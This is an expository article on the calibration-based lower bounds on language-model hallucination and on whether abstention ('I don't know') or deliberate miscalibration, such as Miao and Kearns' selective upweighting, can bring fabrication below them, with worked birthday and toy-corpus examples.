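# Abstention and deliberate miscalibration as ways around the calibration-based lower bounds on language model hallucination

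## What the lower bounds say and what they assume

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. Researchers have traced hallucinations to many causes, including errors in the training text, outdated facts and questions that rest on a false premise. In 2023 the computer scientists Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that even a model trained on perfectly accurate text must fabricate certain facts at a minimum rate if its probabilities match those of the text in a precise sense. A model whose probabilities don't match can fall below this minimum, and one simple way to break the match is to answer "I don't know" more often than the training text does. How useful this is depends on what the theorem and a stronger version from 2025 require.

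### Base models and arbitrary facts

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible document, usually by assigning one to each next word given the words before it. People can use this distribution to predict text or to generate it, and a model can be good at prediction but bad at generation. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a useful prediction. But a model that composes such sentences from scratch will nearly always write something false, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

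Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model's distribution to a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues text in the manner of its training data. In post-training, they use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the base model behave like an assistant, and often also to reduce hallucination.

An arbitrary fact is one that nobody can infer from other facts, and the standard example is a birthday. Unless the date was in the training text, a model has no basis for preferring one day to another. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. By contrast, a model that has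 learned the rules of arithmetic can safely write 17 < 252395, even though that inequality may never have appeared in any document. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts of this kind, and their theorem does not cover them.

A proof that a model must err has to assume some condition on the model, because many models never err. A model that always outputs "I don't know" (IDK) makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites a random training document word for word, provided the documents are accurate. A model that matched the true distribution of text perfectly would also make no errors, though learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. The first two are useless as models of language, and the condition has to exclude them without assuming the conclusion. Kalai and Vempala chose calibration as the condition.

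### Calibration to the corpus

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on. A forecaster who announces the annual average every morning meets this standard, even though the forecasts are not useful. A learner can realistically achieve calibration, unlike perfect accuracy, so it is a reasonable premise for a theorem.

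Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to generated text, with statements in place of days and frequency in the training distribution in place of rain. The training distribution is the hypothetical, unlimited supply of documents from which the actual training data are a random sample. Here p(y) is the probability that a document from this distribution contains the statement y, and g(y) is the probability that the model's output contains it. The model is calibrated to the corpus if, among all statements to which it gives the same probability g, the average of p equals g, and this holds for every value of g.

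Miscalibration, written Mis, is the distance from this state. Replace each p(y) by its group's average, and measure how much probability one would have to move to turn the resulting distribution into g. When each group holds only statements of equal g, this comes to

Mis = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|,

where the sum runs over the groups B, and p(B) and g(B) are the total probabilities that the training distribution and the model give to a group. The theorem itself allows coarser groups, each a range of probabilities, but the idea is the same.

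To illustrate the definition, suppose there are 100 true facts of some kind, and each appears in 1% of documents. The training data contain 80 of them. The other 20 are unseen, as are 9,980 false statements of the same form. One model gives each seen fact a probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 10,000 unseen statements, giving each 0.002%. These probabilities equal the average true probability in each group, so the model is perfectly calibrated to the corpus, yet it fabricates in 19.96% of its outputs. A second model gives the seen facts 95% in total and the unseen statements 5%. It fabricates in only 4.99% of its outputs, but its miscalibration is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Fabrication is 14.97 percentage points lower than in the first model, which almost equals the increase in miscalibration.

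This kind of calibration applies to the meaning of a statement, whatever its wording. Kalai and Vempala point out that the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated word by word and mostly produced gibberish. They concede that Mis is infeasible to compute for many models, because finding the probability of a statement requires adding up the probabilities of every way of phrasing it. Calibration here is measured against how often the corpus contains a statement. It differs from confidence calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

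### The 2024 bound

In its simplest form the theorem of Kalai and Vempala reads:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − Mis − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The lower bound holds for every training algorithm and architecture, with probability at least 99% over the draw of the facts and the training data. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's outputs that are hallucinations, and n is the number of training documents.

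The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. It serves as an estimate of the missing mass, the unobservable probability that the next fact drawn from the training distribution is absent from the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a classical statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. For any distribution, the share of observations that occur once is close to the probability that the next observation will be new, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. In the toy world, a sample of 160 documents would on average miss about 20 of the 100 facts and contain about 32 exactly once. The monofact rate would then be 32/160, or about 20%, the same as the missing mass.

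The last two terms should be small. With a billion documents, 7/√n is about 0.02%. The term for the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations is 0.03% when falsehoods outnumber truths by a million to one. For birthdays, though, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so this term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is larger than nearly any monofact rate it would be subtracted from. The theorem in this form therefore suits facts that combine many details, such as who ate what, where and when. The 2025 version was the first to give a usable bound for birthdays.

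Kalai and Vempala apply the bound separately to different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches state something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch reports it generates. For references to published papers, the bound is close to zero, because authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and indexes copy them, so few references appear only once. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of the time, so a model can hallucinate far more often than the bound requires. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have another cause, perhaps the models' limited capacity, and that changes to architecture or training could remove them.

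Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to expect that a corpus as large as the web contains many facts that occur only once. Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, and in the power-law distributions common in language, a constant share of items appears only once however large the sample grows. For example, minutes of public meetings are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats.

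### Why the bound holds

The first of the proof's two ideas is that a calibrated model must give unseen statements about the right total probability. In each group the model's total equals the corpus's total, so if every group held only seen or only unseen statements, the model's probability for the unseen ones would equal the missing mass. In mixed groups, averaging shifts some of the unseen facts' probability to seen ones. The expected amount shifted is at most the number of seen facts times the largest expected probability of any single unseen statement, which is tiny when there are very many unseen statements. A miscalibrated model can fall short by at most a further Mis.

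The second idea bounds how much of that probability falls on true statements. Kalai and Vempala reverse the order of events. They draw the training data and train the model first, then settle which unseen statements are true, using the probabilities that remain given the training data. This gives the same joint probabilities as fixing the truth first, but the model is now trained before the truth is settled. So however the model spreads its probability over unseen statements, the expected fraction that falls on true ones cannot exceed the highest chance any one unseen statement has of being true. When facts are arbitrary and falsehoods are many, that chance is close to zero, so almost everything the model generates beyond its training data is false.

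The remaining steps are routine. The Good–Turing estimate replaces the missing mass with the monofact rate. The argument so far bounds only an average, and Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds 99% of the time but includes a large constant, the source of the 300.

The lower bound cannot be raised much in general, because Kalai and Vempala construct a model whose miscalibration is no more than sampling error and whose hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate. This model, the first model of the toy world, memorises the seen facts, guesses uniformly among unseen statements, and divides its outputs between the two according to the monofact rate.

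### The 2025 bound, with prompts and "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem is about models that generate text unprompted. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. In their set-up, each prompt c has a set of possible answers, one of which is correct, chosen at random and independently of all other prompts. That independence is what makes the facts arbitrary. The training text answers prompt c correctly with some probability, which can differ from prompt to prompt, and otherwise contains IDK. It never contains a wrong answer. Any algorithm that trains on N such examples then satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

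err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The symbols stand for the following:

- err is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model's response to a random prompt is a wrong answer. IDK counts as a valid response.
- sr is the singleton rate, the monofact rate adapted to prompts: the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, leaving out IDK responses, divided by N.
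- E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. For birthdays it is 364.
- N is the number of training examples, IDK examples included, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- δ is the miscalibration at a single threshold. Let A be the set of all prompt–response pairs in which the model gives the response a probability above 1/min|E_c|. Then δ = |g(A) − p(A)|, the gap between the share of the model's responses that fall in A and the share of the training distribution that does.

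For birthdays, the second term is now 2/364, or about 0.5%, where the older bound lost 82%. With a billion examples, the third term is also about 0.5%. If sr is 20%, a model with δ near zero must give a wrong date in at least 19% of its responses, which Kalai and colleagues round to 20%. But the third term shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows, and with a million examples it is still almost 12%.

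The proof of this bound differs from the 2024 proof and makes the role of δ easier to see. Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier that labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above the threshold, and invalid otherwise. On an even mix of real training examples and random wrong answers, this classifier can fail in two ways. It can accept a wrong answer, in which case the model gives that answer a sizeable probability and will sometimes output it. Or it can reject a correct one. Then the training distribution puts some probability on responses below the threshold, and a model with small δ must give those responses about the same total probability. Valid responses can account for only a little of it, since each prompt has at most two of them (the right answer and IDK), which is where the 2 in the formula comes from, and each one below the threshold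 gets at most 1/min|E_c|. The rest of the probability below the threshold goes to wrong answers.

Combining the two cases gives a hallucination rate of at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus the small terms and δ. For prompts whose answers never appear in the training data, the classifier's label for each candidate doesn't depend on which answer is drawn as correct, so it is wrong half the time on average. Doubling that error rate gives one, so the full probability of these prompts, the missing mass, counts toward the lower bound on hallucination.

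As in 2024, the bound is nearly the best possible, because a model can be constructed that almost matches it. The model memorises every answer it has seen. For prompts without a known answer, it outputs IDK as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its δ is zero at every threshold, and its hallucination rate is at most slightly above sr.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

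None of this would matter much if real models were badly calibrated from the start. The case that base models are calibrated rests on how developers train them. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log g(x) over examples x from the training distribution, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues consider one very simple adjustment to a finished model. Multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Without prompts, the loss as a function of s is

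L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 − g(A) + s·g(A)),

and its slope at s = 1, where the model is unchanged, is g(A) − p(A). The size of that slope is δ. Say the training distribution has 40% of its probability above the threshold and the model only 30%. The slope is −0.1, and raising s a little would lower the loss. A model in that state has not finished training. At a local minimum the slope is zero, and so is δ.

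The argument assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and that training gets close to a local minimum. Both assumptions seem plausible for large neural networks. The argument establishes calibration at only one threshold, which is weaker than the calibration at all levels in the 2024 definition but is enough for the 2025 bound. Existing measurements support this conclusion. OpenAI's published curves for GPT-4 show good calibration before reinforcement learning, though on a multiple-choice exam and not on freely generated statements.

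Low loss alone does not force a model to hallucinate, as an example from Kalai and Vempala shows. Suppose a base model is altered so that 99% of the time it outputs only the word "yay" and otherwise behaves as before. It now hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its outputs, yet its loss has risen by at most the logarithm of 100, less than 7 bits per document, which is small compared with the information in a long document. But the altered model is badly miscalibrated, and its loss has a steep slope, so further pretraining would quickly undo the change. The pressure towards calibration, and with it towards hallucination, comes from the small, easy reductions in loss that remain when the loss is already low.

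### What the bounds take for granted

Both theorems assume training data without errors. This makes them stronger, because it rules out the obvious explanation that models repeat falsehoods they have read. Kalai and colleagues expect higher hallucination rates when the training text contains errors, as real text does. Relaxing several other idealisations would probably raise the rates too. The 2025 analysis also assumes that training examples look like dialogues, with prompts from the same distribution as those the language model later receives. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more hallucination where it fails. They say the same of the assumption that each fact has a single wording.

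The 2024 theorem expresses the assumption that facts are arbitrary as a regularity condition, under which every unseen statement, given the training data, is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability. Real facts seldom meet this condition. If each person eats one lunch a day, learning what Alexa Wilkins had on Tuesday rules out every other Tuesday lunch for her. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a relaxed condition, under which the most likely unseen statement may be up to r times as likely as the average one, and the term with the 300 grows by the factor r. This works as long as there are enough falsehoods to keep the product small. It fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn that pattern and may then hallucinate less. Facts also overlap, since a record of Tuesday's lunch implies that Wilkins has been to that restaurant. The 2024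 model also assumes that each document contains at most one fact, and Kalai and Vempala grant that documents with several facts might bring the true minimum below their bound.

Falsehoods must also far outnumber truths. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the 2025 formula subtracts 2 and gives a negative lower bound, which is no constraint. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem, with no δ term, for multiple-choice questions without an IDK option.

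### Abstention inside the bounds

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem does not require a model to state a fact, so it still applies to a model that may say "I don't know" (IDK), though the paper's title may suggest otherwise. They allow documents that state no fact and represent them by a special "empty fact", which counts as true by definition, so a model that outputs such a document has not hallucinated. They do not discuss IDK as a response. The closest they come is a footnote on prompts with a false premise, where they remark that a model is unlikely to break off and admit ignorance if its training data contain no such retractions. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues listed the absence of IDK as a gap in the earlier work, which is fair as a description of what that work discussed.

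The 2025 bound explicitly allows abstention. IDK is a valid response to every prompt, and the training text may contain any amount of it. The matching construction abstains as often as that text and still errs at about the singleton rate. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that accurate training data with plenty of abstentions would not resolve most hallucinations.

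However, abstentions in the training text do reduce the lower bound, because IDK examples count towards N in the singleton rate (sr) but can never be singletons. If 60% of the training examples are IDK, sr cannot exceed 40%, and a calibrated model will itself abstain about 60% of the time. Calibration rules out abstaining more than that. A model that replaces some of its guesses with extra IDK responses gives IDK more probability than the training distribution does, and the excess enters the 2024 bound through Mis and the 2025 bound through δ.

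## The view that abstention removes the problem

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining more often. In their view, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because pretraining pushes those towards calibration. An assistant doesn't have to stay calibrated to its training text, and it can output IDK whenever it lacks the answer. This contradicts the claim, common in science journalism and theoretical papers, that language models can never stop hallucinating.

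Their counterexample is a program with a question-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed calculations such as 3 + 8, and outputs IDK for anything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood. It counts as a language model under the theorem, which holds for every architecture.

A model that always outputs IDK is an even simpler counterexample. When Vempala presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in December 2025, he stated the theorem roughly, then remarked that it couldn't be true because such a model would never hallucinate. The miscalibration term δ resolves the contradiction. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, works through this case. IDK is the only response above the threshold. It makes up all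 of the model's output but only a small share of the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound allows a hallucination rate of zero.

Abstention can prevent errors without making models more accurate. In an article for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of a model's size or ability to search, because some real questions have no answer that anyone can find. A model can still avoid errors on those questions by abstaining. They also argue that a model doesn't have to be large to abstain when it should. A small model with no ability in Māori can output IDK to every question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to work out how confident to be in each answer. That is true, but it also means that abstention is easiest for a model that can't answer any of the questions.

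Vempala said in his talk that he saw no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero. The theorem does permit this, and a small example shows exactly what a model loses in exchange.

### Birthdays, with and without abstention

Suppose the training text contains only correct answers to birthday questions and never IDK. A model has learned every date in that text, but 20% of the questions it receives are about people who do not appear there. For each person, 364 dates are wrong, so the threshold in the definition of δ is 1/364.

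The singleton bound includes a term for sampling error. Kalai and colleagues derive it from a more general theorem that has no such term and holds for every model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

V_c, the set of valid responses to prompt c, contains the right date and IDK. The proof builds a classifier from the model, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is that classifier's error rate. The classifier is wrong half the time about unseen people and never about the others, so err_iiv is 10%. The lower bound is therefore 20% − 2/364 − δ, or 19.45% − δ.

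An auditor could estimate δ by sampling responses from the model and from the training text, then comparing the share of each that falls in A, the set of responses above the threshold. The table lists these shares as g(A) and p(A). All four models give the right date for every person they have seen, so those dates are always in A and contribute 80 percentage points to each share. The models differ only in their responses about unseen people.

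| Response about an unseen person | In A, besides the known dates | g(A) | p(A) | δ | Lower bound | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | Nothing | 80% | 80% | 0 | 19.45% | 19.95% |
| Always IDK | IDK | 100% | 80% | 20% | None | 0 |
| IDK half the time, otherwise a random date | IDK | 90% | 80% | 10% | 9.45% | 9.97% |
| Always the same date | That date | 100% | 80.05% | 19.95% | None | 19.95% |

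The model that picks a random date is calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues use it to show that their bound is nearly the best possible. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so A contains nothing about unseen people. It is wrong in 364 of 365 guesses, so its hallucination rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.95%.

When the model always abstains on unseen people, IDK has a probability of 100% and enters A. The training text never contains IDK, so the share of its probability in A stays at 80%, while the model's share rises to 100%. The lower bound is then slightly negative, so it imposes no constraint. If the model abstains half the time, IDK has a probability of 50%, still far above the threshold, and each date has a probability of about 0.14%, below it. Both δ and the hallucination rate are then halfway between their values for a model that never abstains and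 one that always does.

In these figures, if a model outputs IDK with probability q for each unseen person and otherwise guesses at random, δ is 20% × q and the hallucination rate is almost exactly 20% × (1 − q). (Below q = 1/364, IDK is not in A and δ is zero, but so little abstention makes no practical difference.) Raising δ by one percentage point therefore lowers the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. Abstaining loses very few correct answers, because a random date is right only once in 365 tries.

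A model can raise δ without hallucinating less, for example by always naming the same date, say 1 January. The date has a probability of 1 and so belongs to A, but it is the true birthday of only about one unseen person in 365. The model therefore departs from its training text almost as far as the full abstainer does, but makes as many errors as the calibrated guesser. If a model instead splits its probability for each unseen person equally between IDK and 1 January, its hallucination rate is about 10% and its δ is still about 20%, so it achieves half the full abstainer's reduction in hallucinations for the same δ.

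δ measures how much probability lies above the threshold, whether it falls on IDK or on a false date. An auditor can't tell from a δ of 20% whether the model abstains or gives false answers. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated. The inference is sound for facts a model could not have learned, since a low hallucination rate on those facts requires miscalibration, but miscalibration does not guarantee a low rate.

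The bound also applies only where the model lacks knowledge. A model that had learned every birthday would make no errors and have a δ of zero. Its classifier would be perfect, so the bound would not require any errors. At the other extreme, Kalai and colleagues note that a uniform distribution, which requires no knowledge of the language, also has a δ of zero. In the birthday example, such a model would pick a random date for everyone, even Einstein, and be wrong 99.7% of the time.

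### When the training text contains "I don't know"

Since δ measures departure from the training text, one might try to change the text instead of the model. The 2025 set-up allows for this by defining α_c as the probability that the training text answers prompt c rather than containing IDK. Kalai and colleagues give "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as one of their examples of valid training text.

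Suppose α_c is 0.5 for everyone, and the same 20% of questions concern people whose dates the model has never seen. The calibrated guesser, as Kalai and colleagues define it in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, then outputs IDK half the time for every person, seen or unseen. Its hallucination rate is

0.2 × 0.5 × 364/365 ≈ 9.97%,

which is half of what it was, and δ is still zero. Its responses about unseen people are exactly those of the half-abstaining model in the table, which had a δ of 10%. The only difference is that the training text now abstains as well.

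But the new model also outputs IDK half the time when asked about people whose birthdays it has learned, so correct answers fall from 80% of its responses to 40%. The error rate among the answers it does give is still 19.95%.

This happens because α_c describes the people who wrote the text. Someone who writes an obituary knows the date of birth and includes it. A model whose training data leave out that obituary doesn't know the date, but it has learned from similar documents that such questions usually get an answer. Conversely, a forum user may not know a celebrity's birthday even though it appears on a thousand other pages. A calibrated model expresses ignorance as often as the writers did, which may have little to do with the gaps in its own knowledge.

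Abstentions in the text help much more if they are concentrated on the people the model hasn't seen. If α_c were 0.1 for those people and 1 for everyone else, the calibrated guesser would hallucinate in only about 2% of its responses and would still give every answer it knows. In real text, though, abstentions are probably rarer for unseen people than for others. People seldom publish anything just to say they don't know a stranger's birthday, and most documents about an obscure person come from someone who knows the facts.

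Even the halving depends on adding the IDKs to the existing answers. If they instead replace half of the answers in a text of fixed size, the text contains fewer dates. When every person comes up equally often, halving the number of answers raises the share of people who are unseen from 20% to about 45% (the square root of 0.2), because the chance of missing a person falls exponentially with the number of answers. The calibrated guesser abstains on half of these people and guesses on the rest, so its hallucination rate rises slightly, to about 22%.

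There is therefore good reason to accept the conclusion in *Nature* that including many abstentions in the training text would not resolve most hallucinations. Developers could instead add abstentions exactly where a particular model has gaps, but they would have to test that model first to find them. This is a task for post-training, and a model that learns from such examples no longer matches the original text.

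### From a model that never errs to a useful one

A program can avoid falsehoods simply by refusing to answer. The view that abstention removes the problem depends on the stronger claim that developers can train a model that abstains when it lacks the answer and still answers most of the questions it could get right. The database with a calculator does not establish this, because people wrote down its answers in advance and it can answer nothing else of interest.

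Learning theorists drew the same distinction in the 1980s. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) helped establish a framework in which a learner must never give a wrong answer but may respond "I don't know". A learner that always abstains meets this requirement, as *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) explains, so the framework also requires that, with high probability, the learner abstains on only a small fraction of cases. The share it answers is its coverage. Rivest and Sloan showed that a learner can acquire, in reasonable time, any concept that a Boolean circuit can represent, but it needs a teacher who breaks the concept into parts and teaches one part per lesson.

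Without such help, requiring certainty can lead to a very large number of abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) discusses a related framework in which a learner sees cases one at a time and may predict only when it is certain. Suppose each case is a string of n binary digits, and exactly one string has the label "positive". If mistakes are allowed, the learner can predict "negative" every time until it sees the positive string, and it will be wrong only once. A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain until it has seen 2ⁿ − 1 strings, which is 1,048,575 abstentions for n = 20.

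One older argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from the theory of computation. No program, however much data it has, can correctly decide every yes-or-no question of certain kinds, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so a system that must answer all of them will sometimes be wrong. As it stands, this argument does not apply to systems that may abstain, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what remains of it for them.

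One of Imamura's examples concerns formal theories such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, which prove some sentences, refute others and leave the rest undecided. Suppose a program always stops with Yes, No or IDK, and answers Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one. The sentences to which it answers Yes then form a set that includes everything provable and nothing refutable, and the program decides which sentences belong to it. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can do this. A program that always stops and never errs must therefore answer IDK to some sentences that the axioms settle.

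The obstacle is the need to output IDK. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof or a refutation of the sentence if there is one. But if the axioms leave the sentence undecided, the search never ends, so the program never outputs IDK.

Imamura presents this as a consequence of classical results, and as a worst case that gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate. In practice, the result is a weak objection to Kalai and colleagues. A program could search only for proofs below a certain length, output IDK if it finds none, and still answer many questions without error. The result doesn't apply to birthdays, which fit in a finite list, or to simple calculations. Imamura points out that even the full theory of arithmetic with addition alone has a procedure that decides whether any given sentence is true.

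A more practical difficulty is that a model learns from examples of text, which don't come with a list of everything that is true. *No Free Lunch* (2024) proves that learning a generative model that doesn't hallucinate is statistically impossible unless the learning process includes some knowledge of the set of true facts. It becomes possible if that set belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. However, the proposed methods are computationally inefficient. Horokh and Rizzo explain that birthdays have a large VC dimension because any assignment of dates to people is possible, so the dimension grows with the number of people and each birthday has to be learned individually.

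Knowing that IDK is always an acceptable response means knowing a little about which responses are valid. That is enough to build a model that never errs, since it can always answer IDK, but not to identify which other responses are safe. Kalai and colleagues mention a 2018 algorithm by Steve Hanneke, Kalai and others that gets this information by asking a judge, such as a person, whether particular outputs are valid. It needs only a reasonable amount of data, but it is also computationally inefficient.

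The birthday example has none of these difficulties. The training text is free of errors, and every question has one answer. A model that keeps a list of the people it has seen, and abstains on everyone else, answers 80% of questions, all correctly. So in the theorem's setting, a useful model that never hallucinates is no harder to build than the calibrated guesser. This is the best argument for the view.

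A neural network does not store a list of the facts in its training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that it is less reliable than a database of publication titles would be, and they explain invented references this way. A network can garble facts from its training data and correctly infer facts that were not there, so whether a fact was in the data is only a rough guide to whether the model will get it right.

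Longer responses make the task even harder. When a user asks for a biography, a model may state dozens of facts, and Kalai and colleagues count the whole response as an error if any of them is false. If a biography contains 20 details, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that it contains a falsehood is about one in three. The model should leave out doubtful details rather than refuse to write biographies. To do that, it has to estimate its accuracy on many separate details within one response.

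*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of Kalai and colleagues, argues that current models cannot make such judgements at all. It claims that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, cannot distinguish a rare pattern from missing information, because both produce only weak signals inside the network. On this account, no internal state corresponds to "I don't know". A transformer outputs these words when the context resembles contexts in which it learned to output them, and otherwise it hallucinates, however strongly its training rewards abstention.

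This is a fair description of the calibrated guesser, which outputs IDK as often as the writers of its training text did, but it is too strong as a claim about every transformer. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and others, who found that a model's internal activations and its responses to questions about its own knowledge help predict whether its answers are right. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday suggest that inconsistency is another signal, since a model that knew the date would presumably have repeated it. Kalai and colleagues tested this idea in early 2026 by having four leading models answer every question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors as a result.

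Abstention needs only a measurable signal that is weaker when the model is wrong, not a concept of ignorance inside the network. But an imperfect signal misses some errors. The consistency check, for example, would never catch the model that always answers 1 January. A model that abstains often enough to remove these errors too will also withhold some correct answers.

OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models show that abstention can prevent many wrong answers and still leave many others. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and answered 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% wrongly. Because these are different models, abstention may not explain the whole difference in error rates. gpt-5-thinking-mini was also still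 wrong on about 54% of the questions it answered.

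## The view that deliberate miscalibration reduces fabrication

A model can also go below the lower bound without abstaining, if it gives more probability to facts it has learned and less to everything else. The second model in the toy world of 100 facts does this, which lowers its hallucination rate from 20% to 5%. Miao and Kearns tested whether developers could produce this shift on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025; published in PNAS in February 2026).

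### Diluting false statements

A model that only recites its training documents gives zero probability to every document it hasn't seen, so its loss on new text is infinite. Kalai and Vempala's model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time avoids this problem because it gives every document at least a hundredth of the base model's probability. Its loss is therefore higher than the base model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits per document.

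The same trick works with recited training documents in place of "yay". In the toy world, a model that recites seen facts 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like the calibrated model makes false statements in only 0.2% of its outputs. Its loss rises by the full 6.64 bits on an unseen fact but falls slightly on a seen fact, because the model gives each seen fact a probability of about 1.25% instead of 1%. On average, the loss rises by only about 1.1 bits.

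A model can therefore eliminate nearly all fabrication with only a small increase in the loss that pretraining minimises. But 99.8% of this model's output repeats its training data. The practical question is whether a much milder intervention also works.

### Repeating examples in a bigram model

Measuring miscalibration exactly requires knowing the true distribution of facts, so Miao and Kearns constructed one. They took 20,000 facts about films from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They set how common each fact was by drawing its number of copies from a chosen distribution. The most useful was the Pareto distribution, under which a few facts can be far more common than the rest.

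They then sampled 5,000 training examples and fitted a bigram model, which chooses each entry based only on the one before it. They generated 5,000 lists with the model and counted any list not among the 20,000 facts as a hallucination. Such a model can easily mix details from two films, since after "science fiction" it may choose the year of a different science-fiction film.

When frequencies followed a Pareto distribution, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 45% as the monofact rate went from 0% to 80%. Hallucination rates were well below the monofact rate, which the theorem permits if the models are miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns did find that, even before they intervened, miscalibration was higher where the monofact rate was higher. The pattern was much weaker when they drew the number of copies from a Gaussian distribution, but then the monofact rate only varied between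 about 70% and 90%.

They also ran a version of this test on a large model, Google's Gemini, by putting invented statements into its prompt. As before, hallucination rose with the monofact rate when the frequencies followed a Pareto distribution, but showed no relationship with it over the narrow range of monofact rates that a Gaussian allowed.

Next, Miao and Kearns kept the training facts fixed and gave some examples extra weight, a technique they call selective upweighting. In the bigram model, they counted each chosen example one more time and then rescaled the probabilities. This adds no new facts, so the missing mass stays the same. For the same reason, the monofact rate in the bound has to come from the original sample. Copying every example would reduce the monofact rate to zero without reducing the number of unseen facts.

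Upweighting the first 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, sharply increased miscalibration and reduced hallucination, in some cases by half. The reductions were largest where the monofact rate was high. As the number of upweighted examples approached 5,000, miscalibration returned to its original level, because doubling every count leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The effect therefore depends on weighting some examples more than others, not on the total amount of repetition.

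The size of the reduction is hard to explain. Counting 312 of 5,000 examples a second time raises their share of all counts from 6.2% to 11.7%, which should leave most of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. The pseudocode in an early version of the paper suggests a possible reason. It adds 1 to entries in a table that is labelled as counts in one routine and as probabilities in another. Adding 1 to a probability would have a much larger effect, and nearly every generated list would then begin with an actor from one of the 312 examples. If the code did this, the bigram result would be closer to the recitation mixture than to a small adjustment.

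### Measuring the shift without the true distribution

Miao and Kearns calculate miscalibration by sorting statements into bins according to the probability the model gives them. The upper edge of each bin is about 11% above its lower edge. They then compare the total probability that the model gives to each bin with the total under the true distribution. Nobody knows the true distribution of real text, so they also derive an empirical version of the bound, in which a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over the bins replaces Mis. For two distributions p and g, this divergence is

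KL = Σ p(B) ln(p(B) ÷ g(B)),

where the sum runs over the bins B. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, guarantees that the distance used in Mis is at most √(KL/2). A bound that subtracts this larger quantity is therefore still valid, but it is weaker. For the toy model that gives seen facts 95%, Mis is 0.15 and √(KL/2) is about 0.26. Since the missing mass is only 0.20, the weaker bound would no longer require that model to hallucinate at all, although it does so in 5% of its outputs.

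Miao and Kearns also use the bins to explain why upweighting works. They argue that it moves probability into the bins where the model is already confident. A bigram model tends to give high probability to lists that appear often in its training data, while each of the many possible splices has a low probability. Raising the probability of the frequent lists leaves less for the splices. This explanation assumes that the model's confident statements are true, which is safe when the training data contain no errors.

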